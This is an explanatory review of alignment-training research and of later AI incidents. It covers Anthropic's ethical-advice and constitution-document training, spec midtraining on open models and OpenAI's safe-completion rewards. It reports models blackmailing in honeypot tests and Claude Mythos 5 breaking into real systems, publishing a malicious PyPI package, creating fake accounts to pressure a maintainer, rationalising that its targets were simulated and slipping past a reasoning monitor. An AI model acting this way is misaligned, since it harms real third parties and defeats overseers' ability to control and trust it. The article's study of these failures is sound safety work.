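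The assistant declined the harmful option in both sets but gave different amounts of thought to why. In one transcript generated without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats rules out sabotaging a competitor in a sentence or two and spends most of its answer on its goals. In one generated with the instruction, an AI tempted to alter performance data works through its obligations, notes that the change would be falsification, and plans to object openly and through proper channels.

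This is the study's best evidence that answer quality matters. The transcripts all used the same kind of scenario and recorded the right action, but misbehavior after training was a fifth as common with the better-reasoned answers. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. The finding also matches what Zhang and colleagues found with jailbreaks.

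### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the ethical advice dataset, unlike in the test, the user has the dilemma, the assistant only gives advice, and nobody threatens to replace it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated outage, and suggests speeding up the approval process before weakening it.

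Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The two datasets differed in their answers as well as their prompts, so this result alone doesn't show that prompts unlike the test teach a model more than prompts that resemble it. In an extra step for the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit that text more closely.

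Without this rewriting of the answers, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, only three points below the rate with no added training. Without a similar step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. The new kind of prompt therefore did little without excellent answers. Training on scenarios like the test had reached about 3% with only the added instruction, though it used ten times as many tokens. Measuring how much the distance between training and test matters would require rewriting the answers to those scenarios in the same way, which Kutasov and colleagues don't report doing.

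Using training data unlike the test also keeps the test informative. A model trained on near-copies of a honeypot may learn to pass the honeypot and little else. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. The comparison between released models is weaker evidence because they differ in many other ways.

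### Documents, stories and unused tools

The researchers also tried teaching the constitution itself by training a base model on synthetic documents about it. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then split them into several thousand subtypes and wrote documents for each. Another copy of Claude rewrote every draft, and a final scoring step removed those that didn't fit the constitution.

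A large collection of these documents, including many fictional stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from a base model with little other safety training, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories that portrayed good psychological health, such as an AI setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly, reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

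The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, but the smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, so breadth, quality and volume all changed together. The form of the data also mattered, since models learned the facts in the constitution less well when the researchers turned documents into questions and answers with the same content.

The clearest test of breadth came in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's existing tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the requests and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. Mixing in these versions made honeypot scores improve faster during training, an effect the researchers describe in the results section as "small but significant".

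Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so this change gave the model no better examples to copy, and the improvement must have come from the prompts. However, the tools and system prompts changed together. Some system prompts included arguments that helping with the harmful request was acceptable, so the new prompts may have been harder as well as more varied.

In a test with smaller models, gains from the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that these methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training rewards cheating. They can't fully explain why documents work better than chat, and most of their experiments used small and mid-sized models. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but they say this doesn't guarantee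 safety in other situations.

### A test on open models

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a similar idea on models that anyone can download. This group is different from the earlier ones led by researchers named Li, but Kutasov helped supervise it. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, the method trains a model on synthetic documents about the spec, then fine-tunes it on examples of the behavior.

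In a small experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, documents seen before fine-tuning affected what a model learned from the fine-tuning examples. The examples expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model was first trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The examples fit both explanations, so the documents determined which one each model extended to new topics.

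For the safety test, the spec discussed self-preservation, explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations. In the test, the model acted as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has chances to leak company data or put an employee in danger.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
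|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents and then fine-tuning reduced misaligned behavior much more than either step did alone. On Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues matched ordinary fine-tuning with about one-fortieth as many fine-tuning examples by using the documents first. The documents added 41 million tokens, however, so the overall saving in data was smaller. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up with the combined method when it had enough examples, and both brought misaligned behavior close to zero.

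The result supports Anthropic's finding that chat data can improve behavior in agents. Although the training differed greatly from the test in form, the result is weaker evidence of generalization than it may seem, because the spec dealt directly with the motives that the test was designed to provoke.

Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with splitting them into narrower ones at a fixed size, which few other studies have done. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. The last two were equally long, and all three used the same amount of training data.

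Adding more specific rules or explanations to the spec reduced misaligned behavior. The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more specific rules, and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A narrow rule can't cover every situation, and explaining a rule's purpose may make a model less likely to exploit its wording. But this comparison varied the text of the spec, so it doesn't show whether a developer should write better answers or collect more prompts for fine-tuning.

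### When the definition of a good answer changes

The baseline with written reasoning in that study imitates part of deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the safety policy for that kind of request and an instruction to consult it. OpenAI records the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model that can see the policy filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt, so the model in training has to learn to apply it from memory, much as with STAR-1. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The Qwen baseline left out that stage, so its results are weak evidence about the complete method.

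Deliberative alignment changed the reasoning in the data, but the model still had to choose between complying and refusing, which can make its behavior depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

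OpenAI replaced this approach with safe-completion training, which judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The supervised examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior used to rule out requests for advice on wrongdoing, but now depends on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms, though it should still refuse a user who states an intention to do harm.

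In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\times s.$$

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A stock refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, while safe general advice that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, so training favors the advice over the refusal. But an answer that slightly violates the safety policy, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, would get 0.63 and beat the safe advice. Yuan and colleagues say the method maximizes helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the formula alone doesn't ensure this.

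OpenAI compared the methods in two ways. The first was a controlled experiment with two models similar to o4-mini. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data, and differed only in the method of safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but also differed from o3 in many other ways. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people judged pairs of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

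| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe completions made the model much more helpful and slightly safer. In the controlled comparison, they also reduced clearly unsafe answers by a third. OpenAI found a similar pattern when it used automated graders to assess responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on requests with an unclear purpose and stayed about the same on plainly malicious ones, except for a slight drop on malicious requests about illicit behavior. The model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

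On malicious prompts, the automated helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale partly explains the rise, because hard refusals get the lowest score and answers get credit for offering safety advice or alternatives. The human judgments are better evidence that people prefer the new answers.

The controlled experiment suggests that response quality matters, if "quality" includes a better idea of what the model should do. OpenAI got the improvement without a wider range of prompts. But the example answers, the policy and the reward all changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. A team that improved its refusals without questioning whether refusal was the best response could miss most of this gain.

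### Gaps exposed by later incidents

Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onward, according to Kutasov and colleagues in May 2026. Serious failures have occurred since then. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret data from a simulated target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the contractor's setup left the connection open.

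In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that everything was a simulation. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A pessimistic agent that was unsure whether its target was real would have treated it as real.

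The company found two recurring faults: reasoning biased toward conclusions that let the task continue, and recklessness in pursuing it. Earlier system cards, the reports that accompany new models, had described milder cases. In one, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. In another, Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes for user credentials.

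Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case from July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

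Some of the exercises mistakenly prohibited the only intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

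Like the Claude 4 blackmail, these failures appeared in kinds of situations that the developer hadn't prepared for. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. This gap in testing doesn't show that the training data had a matching gap. The company searched its training for what caused the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behavior appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on.

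One Anthropic result points toward breadth. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. The extra tasks may have helped because they were varied, or only because they increased the amount of safety training.

The incidents also complicate the case for teaching reasons. Mythos 5 readily produced reasons, but many were bad ones that served the task. They were persuasive enough that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the PyPI incident. If a developer uses a similar model to judge the reasoning in training examples, it may approve bad arguments too. Reasons count toward quality only if they are sound and determine what the model does, as Wang, Qin and colleagues also found when they tied each answer to a safety score.

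In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks updated training caused the drop. AISI also found less of this behavior in newer models but, according to XenoSpectrum, can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognized a test. In Anthropic's recreation, recognizing a test seemed to have the opposite effect, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The drop is therefore uncertain evidence of how these models would act outside a test.

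### The limits of self-reporting

A developer's report can establish that a change in data changed a particular model's score on a particular test. Outsiders usually can't get that evidence because they have neither the unfinished models nor the training data. In the rewriting experiment, for example, Anthropic removed one step and the misbehavior returned, which is hard to explain except by the quality of the answers. The report also gives enough detail for another laboratory to try the process.

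Summaries in such reports need checking against the results. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* states that ethical advice reduced misbehavior "to zero" and that unused tools helped "substantially". The results show a misbehavior rate of about 1% with the advice and a small gain from the tools. Readers also cannot know how many unsuccessful experiments a company left out.

Explanations of why a model failed are less reliable than measurements. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its first three cybersecurity incidents mainly to operational errors and accepted Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

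A clean test result is weak evidence because it covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the PyPI incident. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and still missed one that staff came across later. A company has little reason to invent its own failures, so the incidents it reports are credible, but the number it reports is best treated as a minimum.

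Outside investigators can reduce this problem if they get access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine transcripts and interview employees about the four incidents. AISI published its own analysis of the July case the same day Anthropic did. But access depends on the developer's consent, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a case in which Anthropic withheld access.
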